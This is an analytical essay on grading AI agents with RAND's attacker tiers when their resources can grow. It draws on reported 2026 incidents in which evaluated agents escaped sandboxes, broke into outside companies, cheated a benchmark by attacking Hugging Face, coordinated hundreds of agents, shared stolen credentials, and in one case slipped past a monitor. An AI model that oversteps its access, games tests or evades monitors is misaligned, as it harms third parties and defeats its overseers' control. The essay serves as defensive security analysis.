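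A single scale lets a regulator write "OC3" into a rule and lets two companies compare their plans against it, which would be harder with a list of six ingredients for every attacker. The scale works well for human attackers because most of them fit it closely and a defender can treat insiders as a known exception. It works less well for AI agents with access to their operators' code and data, because among them the exception is the usual case.

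A single tier is still enough for some questions about AI systems. If a software supplier runs the same agent with the same permissions for ten customers, and only the budgets differ, from $500 to $8,000, the supplier can rank the ten deployments by budget. A single tier is also enough when the defender would buy the same protection for either of two candidate tiers.

On every factor RAND uses, the research agents rate at least as high as the coding agent, which rates at least as high as the furniture shop's chat assistant. An auditor could use that order to decide which of the three to inspect first. But labeling one of them "OC3" could mislead a reader into thinking it resembles a crime syndicate.

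A small change can also break the order. If the AI developer gave one agent permission to copy the weights and put the other 199 in a separate deployment without that permission, the first deployment would have more access and the second would have more agents. The developer would then have to report each resource separately or state how many agents it considers equal to one copy of the weights.

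## How AI systems' resources grew during tests in 2026

RAND's third assumption is that an attacker's resources stay roughly fixed during an operation. If it holds for AI systems, an operator can grade a system on the first day and rely on that grade until the deployment ends. The payroll company's coding agent illustrates three ways in which a starting grade can go wrong:

- The company describes the starting position wrongly. It lists the agent as having no internet connection, but the agent has had one since the first day.
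- The company adds resources later, for instance by giving the agent a second repository in the third week.
- The agent acquires resources itself, for instance by finding a working password in an old file and using it.

A wrong description of an AI system's resources doesn't contradict RAND's assumption, because the resources never changed, but it still leaves the company preparing for a weaker attacker than the one it faces. The best evidence on how often these things happen comes from tests in 2026, for which AI developers and a government institute switched off some of the usual safeguards.

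### An environment wrongly believed to be offline

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, the models got into the live systems of a total of three outside organisations. Irregular, a testing company, had supplied the environment. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic and Irregular both believed it was offline, and the prompt told the models that it was.

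| Model | Runs | Outside access on record at the start | What the model held later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | none | one company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | none | an email account, an account on a public software registry, and a security company's credentials |
| an internal research model | 1 | none | access to one company's internet-facing application |

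Correcting the record would not have changed any of RAND's tiers. RAND assumes attackers have an internet connection, because every human hacker has one, and its lower tiers differ in money, skill and infrastructure. Without a connection, an AI system may be unable to attack outsiders at all. An operator who recorded only the tier would therefore have missed the most important error in the inventory.

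The Mythos 5 run also shows that some resources are harder to gain than others. The model was trying to publish a software package on the public registry, which required an email address. The email services it tried first required a phone number, which it couldn't find a way to get for free. It tried several ways to get money for one, but all of them failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model finished with more access but no more money. One failed attempt doesn't prove that AI systems can't raise funds, but payments usually go through companies that check who is paying, whereas anyone who has a password can use it.

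Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in the batch of transcripts that its first scan had missed. The same testing company had built that environment, so mistakes of this kind had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter picked out and found no other incident as severe as the four. This result is more reassuring about the damage than about the records, because the search would not have counted an environment that was open to the internet if the model in it did nothing serious.

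An unnoticed connection very seldom led to a break-in (six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500), but a developer that runs enough tests should expect rare events. The outcome also depended on the model. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the systems were real and carried on, whereas the research model stopped its attack when it reached the same conclusion. In August 2026 Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

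### Resources that operators and users add

Personal agents gain resources in ordinary use. For example, Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Suppose the owner of the furniture shop starts using such an agent and connects another account whenever it would save time.

| Day | What the owner connects | Agent's budget | Agent's access to the owner |
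|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | no cash: OC1 | none |
| 3 | email account | no cash: OC1 | reads and sends the owner's email: OC3, as an insider |
| 10 | payment card with a $2,000 limit | $2,000: OC2 | as before, plus the card |
| 30 | the shop's bank account, which holds $40,000 | $42,000: OC3 | as before, plus the bank account |

Within a month, the agent's budget rises from OC1 to OC3, although the model is the same and nothing has gone wrong. The agent's supplier can see which accounts the owner has connected, and the owner knows how much money is in them, but perhaps neither has combined these facts. The email account may also give the agent more access than its entry indicates, since many other services send password resets to it.

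Users also grant permissions one request at a time. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that they gave each prompt less attention as the number of prompts grew. This suggests that asking the user is a weak check. If an agent made ten requests it didn't need and the user treated them like any others, the user would approve about nine. The 93% figure doesn't measure how fast an agent's resources grow, because many approvals cover a single action and add nothing lasting to those resources.

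Operators' deliberate additions contradict RAND's assumption, but they are the easiest kind of growth to track because a billing account or settings page usually records them.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of AI systems acquiring resources for themselves began inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

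The agents were trying to do well on the test by cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

The table below shows the resources agents held between May and July. Each row covers the whole group of agents, some of which were in unrelated training runs, rather than any one agent. The "package store" is an internal service from which OpenAI's agents could fetch software. As before, each entry has the lowest tier whose description covers it.

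| Date in 2026 | What agents held | People | Infrastructure | Access to OpenAI | Access to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | sandboxes with ordinary tools, a shared login to the package store and a place there to leave notes | unknown | OC2 | OC3, as insiders | none |
| 26 May | also an internet connection, six Hugging Face users' credentials and a relay program on an outside server | unknown | OC2 | OC3, as insiders | six user accounts |
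| 26 June to 4 July | administrator rights over the package store, with two administrator accounts of their own | unknown | OC2 | OC3, as insiders | none reported |
| 6 July | sandboxes and basic use of a rebuilt package store, without the shared login, the notes or the administrator rights | 1 agent per task: OC1 | OC2 | OC3, as insiders | none reported |
| 9 to 10 July | an internet connection, a new message board, control of an outside customer's rented cloud sandbox, a storage account and 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | 76 agents within six hours of the first message: OC4 | OC2 | OC3, as insiders | 14 user accounts |
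| 11 to early 13 July | control of 41 of Hugging Face's live data-processing workers, credentials for its cloud, databases and private network, and copies of four private code repositories | about 700 agents: OC5 | OC3 | OC3, as insiders | OC3, like an insider |
| later on 13 July | administrator rights over the rebuilt package store and the copied data; Hugging Face had cut off access to its systems | unknown | OC2 | OC3, as insiders | none |
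| 19 July | administrator rights over a computing cluster in OpenAI's cloud, and 956 stored secrets | unknown | unknown | OC3, as insiders | none reported |

Some of these grades are matters of judgement. RAND's lower tiers describe outsiders with no access and insiders with a lot, so a stranger who holds a few customers' passwords fits neither. The OC3 grade for infrastructure is based on the number and variety of machines the agents controlled on 11 and 12 July, but another grader might choose OC2.

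The table has no columns for time or budget, because neither clearly grew. The attack on Hugging Face fit within the "several days" that RAND allows an amateur. OpenAI set each agent's computing allowance and hasn't published the figures. Its list of key events from 20 April to 20 July includes no instance of the agents obtaining money. The stolen cloud credentials arguably count towards the budget, since they let their holder use computing that somebody else pays for.

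The number of agents working together grew the most, from one per task on 6 July to about 700 on 11 July. OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of agents for the tests, and many of them began to cooperate. Their infrastructure also grew. By 9 July, the agents were using machines and accounts that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face.

The column for access to OpenAI never changes because RAND puts all insiders in a single tier, regardless of what they can access. That tier covers both a shared login for fetching software and 956 of the company's secrets. An operator who tracked only the tiers would have seen the headcount rise sharply but missed a large increase in access to its own systems.

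The agents' resources also fell. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the package store, which removed the administrator accounts and erased the messages. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. An operator who checked the agents' resources only on 6 July and late on 13 July would have found similar holdings, apart from the administrator rights and the copied data, and would have missed the peak in between.

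The agents gained resources quickly. The first runs that METR reviewed began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first successful internet connection after the rebuild to 00:06. The agents gained administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters less than 13 hours after they could first run code on one of its workers. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, and that the agents also had credentials on four other platforms.

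OpenAI's information about the agents' resources was out of date for much of this time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the agents had lost their access there.

These conditions were unusual. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents mostly looked for help when they had no legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, when it restored the instructions and software that its customers' agents run with, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell more than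 a hundredfold. Most commercial deployments should therefore see far less growth. But a developer's tests are also deployments, and its newest models run with the fewest restrictions during them.

### Gains that passed between runs

The number of AI agents in an operation depends on which runs are counted as part of it. For the July tests at OpenAI, the grade is either at the bottom or the top of the scale, depending on that choice.

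| What the operator grades | Number of agents | Tier for people |
|---|---|---|
| one run | 1 | OC1 |
| the runs that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | OC5 |
| the runs that used the main message board from 8 to 13 July | about 1,200 | OC5, slightly above RAND's figure |
| every run in the tests | tens of thousands | far above OC5 |

A separate inventory of resources for each run would have missed the sharing between agents, even though OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, task and allowance. METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board. When one agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials, it posted them there for the others to use. The inventories would have listed the credentials under that agent, but not under hundreds of others that could have them a moment later.

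Sharing also weakened the limits on time and computing. On 9 July a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the agent that had started the board and a much larger remaining allowance, so the older agent sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others. The older agent's limit still applied to its own run, but its work continued under the new agent's allowance.

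When an agent had little of its allowance left, others sometimes recruited it for experiments that could ruin its own attempt at the task but give the group useful information. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Adding up the resources of separate runs would therefore understate what the agents could do together.

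METR's counts are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material, warning that those agents made mistakes. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that posted them, and estimate from it that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Such errors are far too small to explain the difference between one agent and several hundred.

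Gains can also outlast a deployment. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and that was enough to regain administrator rights. An operator who graded the agents' resources as if the test had started fresh would have missed this material, which was their most valuable resource.

Agents can also carry over what they learn in training, although that belongs under capability or propensity, not resources. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents were using the first message boards, and found that training had reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate. OpenAI removed the board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July, but the habit remained, and agents had a new board two days later.

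The UK's AISI had a similar experience outside its own network. In its tests, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI couldn't remove them by resetting its own machines, so it had to work with GitHub.

The unit to grade is therefore the set of runs that can read what the others leave behind, regardless of which team started them or which model they use. In many deployments, this set will still be a single run, as in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

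### How often AI systems went beyond what they were given

Incidents show that resources can grow, but not how often. Two sets of tests give rates, though each measures something slightly different from growth.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all taken between 25 and 28 July and directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its runs.

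| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| the five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Some of these actions added to an agent's resources. In the most serious case, an agent created several false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, so the agent gained the identities but not the access it was trying to get. A count of unsanctioned actions can therefore include failed attempts to gain resources.

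The 21% for Mythos 5 is also a weak basis for predictions. A single agent took most of the 17 actions in one long effort, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also misled the agent into treating the challenge as unsolvable within its scope. But AISI notes that agents sometimes went beyond their scope even when they had everything they needed.

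Anthropic's test, Siren, is more controlled. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with bait outside the sandbox that would help them finish. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, counts 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. No task included an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use the bait.

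The test distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authority. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. The other figures below come from 杨. The two reports may not use exactly the same scenarios.

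| Model | Reached outside or tried to | Used credentials or files from outside | Used outside resources without reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | not given | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | not given | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | between 21% and 32% | 3.3% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | between 21% and 32% | 3.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The share of scenarios in which the model used something from outside fell more than twelvefold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic isn't sure why, though its researchers suspect that training on respecting boundaries helped.

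The last column, where the newest models do well, helps estimate the chance of harm. Grading resources starts with the first column, because an agent that has opened a file of passwords has those passwords whether or not it uses them. The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in a fifth to a third of scenarios. Some of those attempts failed, so the models' resources grew in a smaller share of scenarios.

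These percentages don't apply directly to ordinary use, because Anthropic had weakened every sandbox, placed bait outside it and removed the safeguards that it uses in its products. A well-built sandbox would give a model fewer chances. When the instructions described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68 to 96%. Adding a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands before they ran reduced the rate of unauthorised use to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

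The best results warrant some caution. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Sandboxes can also have unintended flaws. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated low in severity.

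### Human intruders also gain access

A sceptic could reply that human attackers also gain resources during an attack. A hacker who starts with one employee's password often ends up with an administrator's. If such gains invalidated RAND's assumption, they would have done so for human attackers long ago, yet the scale has been useful.

The reply is right about access, which RAND expects intruders to expand as they go. But RAND assumes that an operation's people, budget and infrastructure are fixed. Only growth in those three counts against that assumption, which rules out many of the most dramatic events of 2026 as evidence.

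| Change during the tests | Does RAND already allow for it? |
|---|---|
| from a shared login to administrator rights at OpenAI | yes, as expanded access |
| from user accounts to internal credentials at Hugging Face | yes, as expanded access |
| from separate agents to about 700 working together | no, this is growth in people |
| control of an outside customer's cloud sandbox and use of a storage account | no, this is growth in infrastructure |
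| failed attempts to obtain money | no growth took place |

Human attackers can also recruit helpers and take over other people's computers during an operation. RAND can mostly ignore this because it happens slowly or an analyst can predict it. A gang has to find recruits, pay them and trust them not to talk, which may take weeks of an operation that lasts months. RAND's budget is a total, so it already includes whatever the gang is likely to spend on extra help. At OpenAI, 53 agents joined the main message board within three hours of its first message, and the attack that grew out of it was over in days.

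A different objection to the growth in people is that the headcount never grew, because OpenAI launched all of those agents itself and the service they communicated through was there from the start. On this view, OpenAI described the starting position wrongly by treating connected agents as isolated. That is a fair reading, but it means counting from the first day every agent that could in principle contact the others. Almost any large deployment would then start at OC5 for people, even one with thousands of agents that never communicate.

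The infrastructure can't be read that way, because the cloud sandbox and the storage account belonged to strangers, and the agents reached them through flaws and leaked passwords that OpenAI didn't know about. Even a complete list of what OpenAI had given its agents would not have included the sandbox or the account.

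## Ways to grade a system whose resources can change

An operator whose AI agents can gain helpers and machines halfway through a deployment can grade them in four ways.

| Method | What the operator does | Where it works well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting grade | grades the holdings on the first day and dates the result | short deployments with few tools | goes out of date without warning |
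| Updated grade | grades again whenever a listed event occurs | resources that the operator adds | depends on noticing the event |
| Profile without a tier | lists each resource and gives no overall grade | choosing particular controls | hard to compare or to write into a rule |
| Highest reachable tier | estimates the highest grade the system could attain before the deployment ends | deciding whether to start a deployment, and for how long | needs probabilities that are hard to measure |

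### Dating and updating the grade

To set a starting grade, the operator lists the system's resources, tests whether the system can access each one, picks a tier and records the date. METR similarly dated its assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally. That assessment covers whole companies instead of single models, applies to February and March 2026, and is designed to be repeated at intervals. The furniture shop's chat assistant could keep the same grade for months, but the payroll company's coding agent could need a new one as soon as it gained further access from an old settings file.

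To keep a grade current, the company decides in advance which events require a new one:

- The agent obtains a credential that isn't in its inventory.
- It connects to a network address outside its permitted range.
- More instances can exchange messages than the inventory allows.
- It gains money or computing credit.

For each event, the company also needs a log that would show it and a person who will do the grading.

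An alert that a model has reached the internet can give staff a lot of warning or very little. In the Mythos 5 run that ended with a malicious software package on a public registry, the model reached the real internet at action 30 and published the package at about action 1,400, according to Anthropic. An alert about the connection would have given staff more than 1,300 actions to intervene. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found a real company's website at about action 1,816 and was downloading its users' email addresses about 25 actions later, so only an automatic block would have been quick enough. The runs in these incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a daily review could have missed an entire run.

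Updating a system's grade works best for resources that the operator adds. An order for more cloud credit goes through an accountant, but an agent can find a password in an old file without anyone approving it. Decoy passwords can help detect such cases. No legitimate task needs them, so any use of one is a reason to grade the agent again. RAND includes such decoys ("honeypots") among its measures for SL3.

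### Reporting a profile without a tier

The company can also publish the list of resources without a tier. A useful list shows how much each resource could grow and how the company knows this.

| Resource | At the start | Could grow to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 5 | 5, unless the agent finds an account that can start more | limit tested |
| Computing | $8,000 | $8,000 plus whatever a stolen billing password would buy | spending cap tested |
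| Access | code repository | unknown | build server not tested |

The last row is the most useful because it shows a test the company still has to do, which a tier would have hidden.

Profiles are harder to compare because often neither of two ranks above the other. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by setting a limit on each line of the profile, for instance by allowing no more than 100 instances to communicate and none to read the model's weights. Someone then has to justify each limit separately.

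### The highest reachable tier

The fourth method is a forecast. Let s(t) be the system's holdings at time t, and let g be the grading function, the rule that turns holdings into a tier. The operator also picks a time limit T and a probability threshold p. The highest reachable tier is the highest tier k for which

P(g(s(t)) ≥ k at some time t ≤ T) ≥ p

This grade is the highest tier that the system has at least probability p of reaching by time T, even if it drops back afterwards. A grade based only on the holdings at time T would miss a case like OpenAI's, where the agents lost many of their gains within days.

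The probability assumes that the system tries to gain resources. A model's good behaviour so far is a poor reason to drop that assumption. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a variant of the same model did so in 38% of runs after Anthropic deliberately trained it in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Anthropic had kept the technical steps easy, so the two models differed mostly in their willingness to attack. An operator who had relied on Opus 4.8's restraint would have needed a new estimate after that training.

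Suppose the payroll company grades its coding agent by budget alone. The agent starts with $8,000 of computing, which makes it OC2. Each day it has a 2% chance of finding a billing password that controls $200,000 of cloud credit, which would make it OC3. Once it has that password, it has a 0.5% chance each day of getting into the company's cloud reseller account, whose $5 million credit line would make the agent OC4. These invented figures give the following results.

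| Time limit | Chance of reaching OC3 | Chance of reaching OC4 | Grade if p = 1% | Grade if p = 10% | Grade if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.0% | 0% | OC3 | OC2 | OC2 |
| 7 days | 13.2% | 0.2% | OC3 | OC3 | OC2 |
| 30 days | 45.5% | 3.5% | OC4 | OC3 | OC2 |
| 90 days | 83.8% | 20.5% | OC4 | OC4 | OC3 |

The same agent can be OC2, OC3 or OC4 depending on the time limit and threshold, so a grade means little without them. A company could take its threshold from RAND, whose rule is to defend against an attack once it has more than a 20% chance of success. At that threshold, the agent would barely be OC4 over 90 days. If the second daily chance were 0.45% instead of 0.5%, the chance of reaching OC4 would be 18.7% and the grade would be OC3. Nobody can estimate a daily chance that precisely, so the company should publish the probabilities along with the tier.

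The grade also depends on which grading function the company chooses. If the company graded by access to its own systems, the agent would be OC3 from the start because it is an insider, and finding the billing password wouldn't change its grade.

### Whether every capable system would reach the top

Under this method, a capable system moves toward the top tier over time only if it has a route to more resources. The agent in the example has such a route, and its chance of reaching OC4 rises to about 97% after two years. That is a fair warning about two-year deployments in which nobody changes a password. The furniture shop's chat assistant would almost certainly stay at OC1 even if it ran on the strongest model available, because it has no tools and only 30 minutes. This assumes the chat software has no flaw that the model could exploit.

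RAND's description of OC5 includes a large headcount, but also up to $1 billion and access that a state has developed over decades. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to OC5 in headcount, but a grading function that requires most of these resources would have placed them far lower.

Growth in money could change this, because an agent can turn money into copies of itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how this might work. An agent earns income online, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet that needs no verified human identity, and pays for its own computing. When its savings exceed the price of a copy, it rents another machine and starts one. If each copy took 20 days to save enough for the next, one agent would become 16 after 80 days, raising its headcount from OC1 to OC4 within a 90-day deployment. After 200 days there would be 1,024, more than OC5's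 1,000. The earning rate here is invented, and the incidents of 2026 include no case of an agent supporting itself this way.

If many of a company's systems end up in the same high tier, the tier no longer distinguishes them. The company can then keep the threshold fixed and report how long each system would take to cross it. The coding agent reaches a 10% chance of OC3 on day 6 and of OC4 on day 56. An agent that reached OC4 in two days would be a more urgent problem, although both would be graded OC4 over 90 days.

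### Tests of resource acquisition

Real estimates would have to come from tests of how well models acquire resources. RepliBench (2025), a benchmark from the UK's AISI, measures skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models were best at simplified versions of getting money and computing, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines.

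In RAND's terms, the models RepliBench tested were better at enlarging their budget than their headcount or infrastructure. In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, agents gained partners, machines and passwords, while Mythos 5 failed to raise any money. The tests were simplified, which probably explains part of the difference. The models in the incidents were also newer, so RepliBench's 2025 scores may understate some of their skills.

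A benchmark score can't simply go into the formula as a probability. AISI points out that a real system would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. If it needed four steps and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. But a system that can try again after a failure has a better chance than a single attempt suggests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try to without being asked.

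Later tests make the model carry out the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent has to break into a machine through a flaw in a web application, extract credentials and set up a working copy of a model there. Palisade Research reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The researchers deliberately made the target machines vulnerable, put them on an isolated network and told the agents what to do, so these rates measure skill under easy conditions.

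A copy can go on to attack another machine, so a headcount might grow without an operator. But Opus 4.6 was copying the weights of Qwen, a weaker model that anyone can download, so the copy would have Qwen's skill. One version of Qwen succeeded in 33% of its own attempts. If its copies did equally well and each had one attempt, a chain of three copies started by Opus 4.6 would succeed about 9% of the time (0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33). Using Opus 4.6's 81% success rate for all three steps would give 53%.

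Two benchmarks measure other parts of the estimate. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) grades models on separate scales for making a working copy and for keeping copies going in different computing environments. The distinction matters for the time limit because a copy that survives the end of a deployment is still running after T. The models tested had serious trouble with persistence, partly because they lost track of context. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests whether agents copy themselves too much and occupy too many resources while doing ordinary work, such as maintaining a service under threat of termination. At least one model replicated in every trial. Models that reasoned step by step copied themselves less, possibly because they were more confident that the task was finished.

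A benchmark also leaves out the boundary around a particular deployment, so the operator has to combine its results with tests of its own systems. METR did something like this when it considered whether AI companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to operate beyond human control. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. To use this judgement about the evidence in the formula, a company would have to decide what probability "plausibly" stands for.

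### Why the number of runs matters

All the probabilities so far are for one deployment, and RAND's scores are likewise for one operation. A company that runs many deployments is exposed to all of them. If deployment i has probability pᵢ of reaching a tier, and the deployments are independent, the chance that at least one of n deployments reaches it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a supplier runs the coding agent for ten customers for 30 days each. Each agent has a 3.5% chance of reaching OC4, which is below the 10% threshold, so each customer can correctly grade its own agent OC3. But the chance that at least one of the ten reaches OC4 is about 30%, which is above the threshold, so the supplier has to prepare for OC4.

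By the same formula, the payroll company would cut the agent's chance of reaching OC4 over 90 days from 20.5% to 10% if it replaced one unbroken deployment with three 30-day deployments, changing its passwords and deleting the agent's notes after each one.

For real systems, the obvious source of a probability is the record of incidents. The six break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 came to about one run in 23,500. If every run had that chance independently, a developer would have a 50% chance of at least one such run after about 16,300 runs (0.693 × 23,500). Other reasonable ways of counting give very different answers.

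| What is counted | Rate | Runs for even odds of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unsanctioned actions in AISI's 2026 tests (10 of 122) | 1 in 12 | 8 |
| Runs with break-ins in Anthropic's July review (6 of 141,006) | 1 in 23,500 | 16,300 |
| Separate incidents in the same review (3 of 141,006) | 1 in 47,000 | 32,600 |
| Runs with break-ins in Anthropic's wider search (7 of about 481 million transcripts) | 1 in 69 million | 48 million |

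The six runs weren't independent. Four of them used the same model on the same exercise and attacked the same company, because its name resembled the fictional target's. In one of the four, the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. One way to account for this is to count each incident once, which doubles the number of runs needed for even odds.

The runs weren't representative of ordinary use either. The July review and AISI's tests both covered cybersecurity exercises without some of the usual safeguards, and many of the actions AISI counted fell short of a break-in. The wider search added hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work, where a break-in was much less likely. So a payroll company shouldn't use any of the four rates to estimate its own.

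An average can also hide a few very risky deployments. The rate of one in 23,500 could mean that every run has the same tiny risk, or that one run in a thousand has a 4.3% risk and the rest have none. A team that ran only the risky kind would reach a 50% chance of at least one occurrence after 16 runs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this unevenness by estimating how likely the model is to misbehave in response to each prompt. They then extend the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error could move the coding agent from one threshold column to the next.

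The approach would be expensive for agents because an operator would have to run an agent many times, whereas Jones and colleagues could often calculate a prompt's probability from a single pass through the model. At the $22.50 an hour that Anthropic's nine agents cost in the experiment described earlier, 100 runs of one scenario, each lasting 10 to 34 hours, would cost $22,500 to $76,500. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope, so extrapolating from its tests would not have covered that scenario.

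Multiplying separate probabilities works only across deployments that share nothing, so it fails when agents can communicate. Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI's agents developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept such cheats. Communication might not greatly raise the chance that at least one agent gains something, but it raises the number that gain it together.

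### Choosing defences when the attacker starts inside

RAND's fourth assumption is that the tier indicates what defence is needed. RAND designed its security levels to stop people from stealing model weights, and it left the protection of a model's integrity and availability to others. The payroll company rents its model, so if its agent rose to OC4, the matching security level would include isolated storage for weights that the company doesn't have.

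An AI developer does have the file, and the higher levels would help the developer against a system already inside, because they limit what can leave as well as who can enter. SL3 lets authorised users handle the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and SL4 adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes of storage. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take more than 11 days to copy, which gives staff time to notice. But a password is small enough to pass through the same limit almost instantly, and much of the damage in 2026 came from passwords. The limit also wouldn't stop an agent from altering training code.

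The tier is an even weaker guide to which controls would work on a particular model. In the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models started from much the same position. Anthropic later checked whether two of its existing controls would have caught the incidents: a filter in its coding tool that checks each action before it runs, and a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model | Actions the filter would have blocked | What the monitor would have done |
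|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | probably missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | caught it, flagging about half of the actions during the attack |
| internal research model | 7% | caught it, mainly because the model described the harm it had done |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor found nothing wrong. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A developer would have done badly relying on the filter with the research model or on the monitor with Mythos 5. The developer could not have predicted this from tiers based on the models' resources, because the models differed in how they behaved.

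Some simple warnings and reminders worked surprisingly well. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to interact with the real company's system 69% of the time. With a banner saying that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and with a firm note from the operator it fell to zero. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder about the limits of its task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. RAND has no reason to recommend such notices against human attackers, but they can work on an AI system that is trying to complete an assigned task. A system hiding goals of its own might ignore them, so an operator would still need limits that the system can't choose to ignore.

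The four methods would lead the payroll company to different defences for its coding agent.

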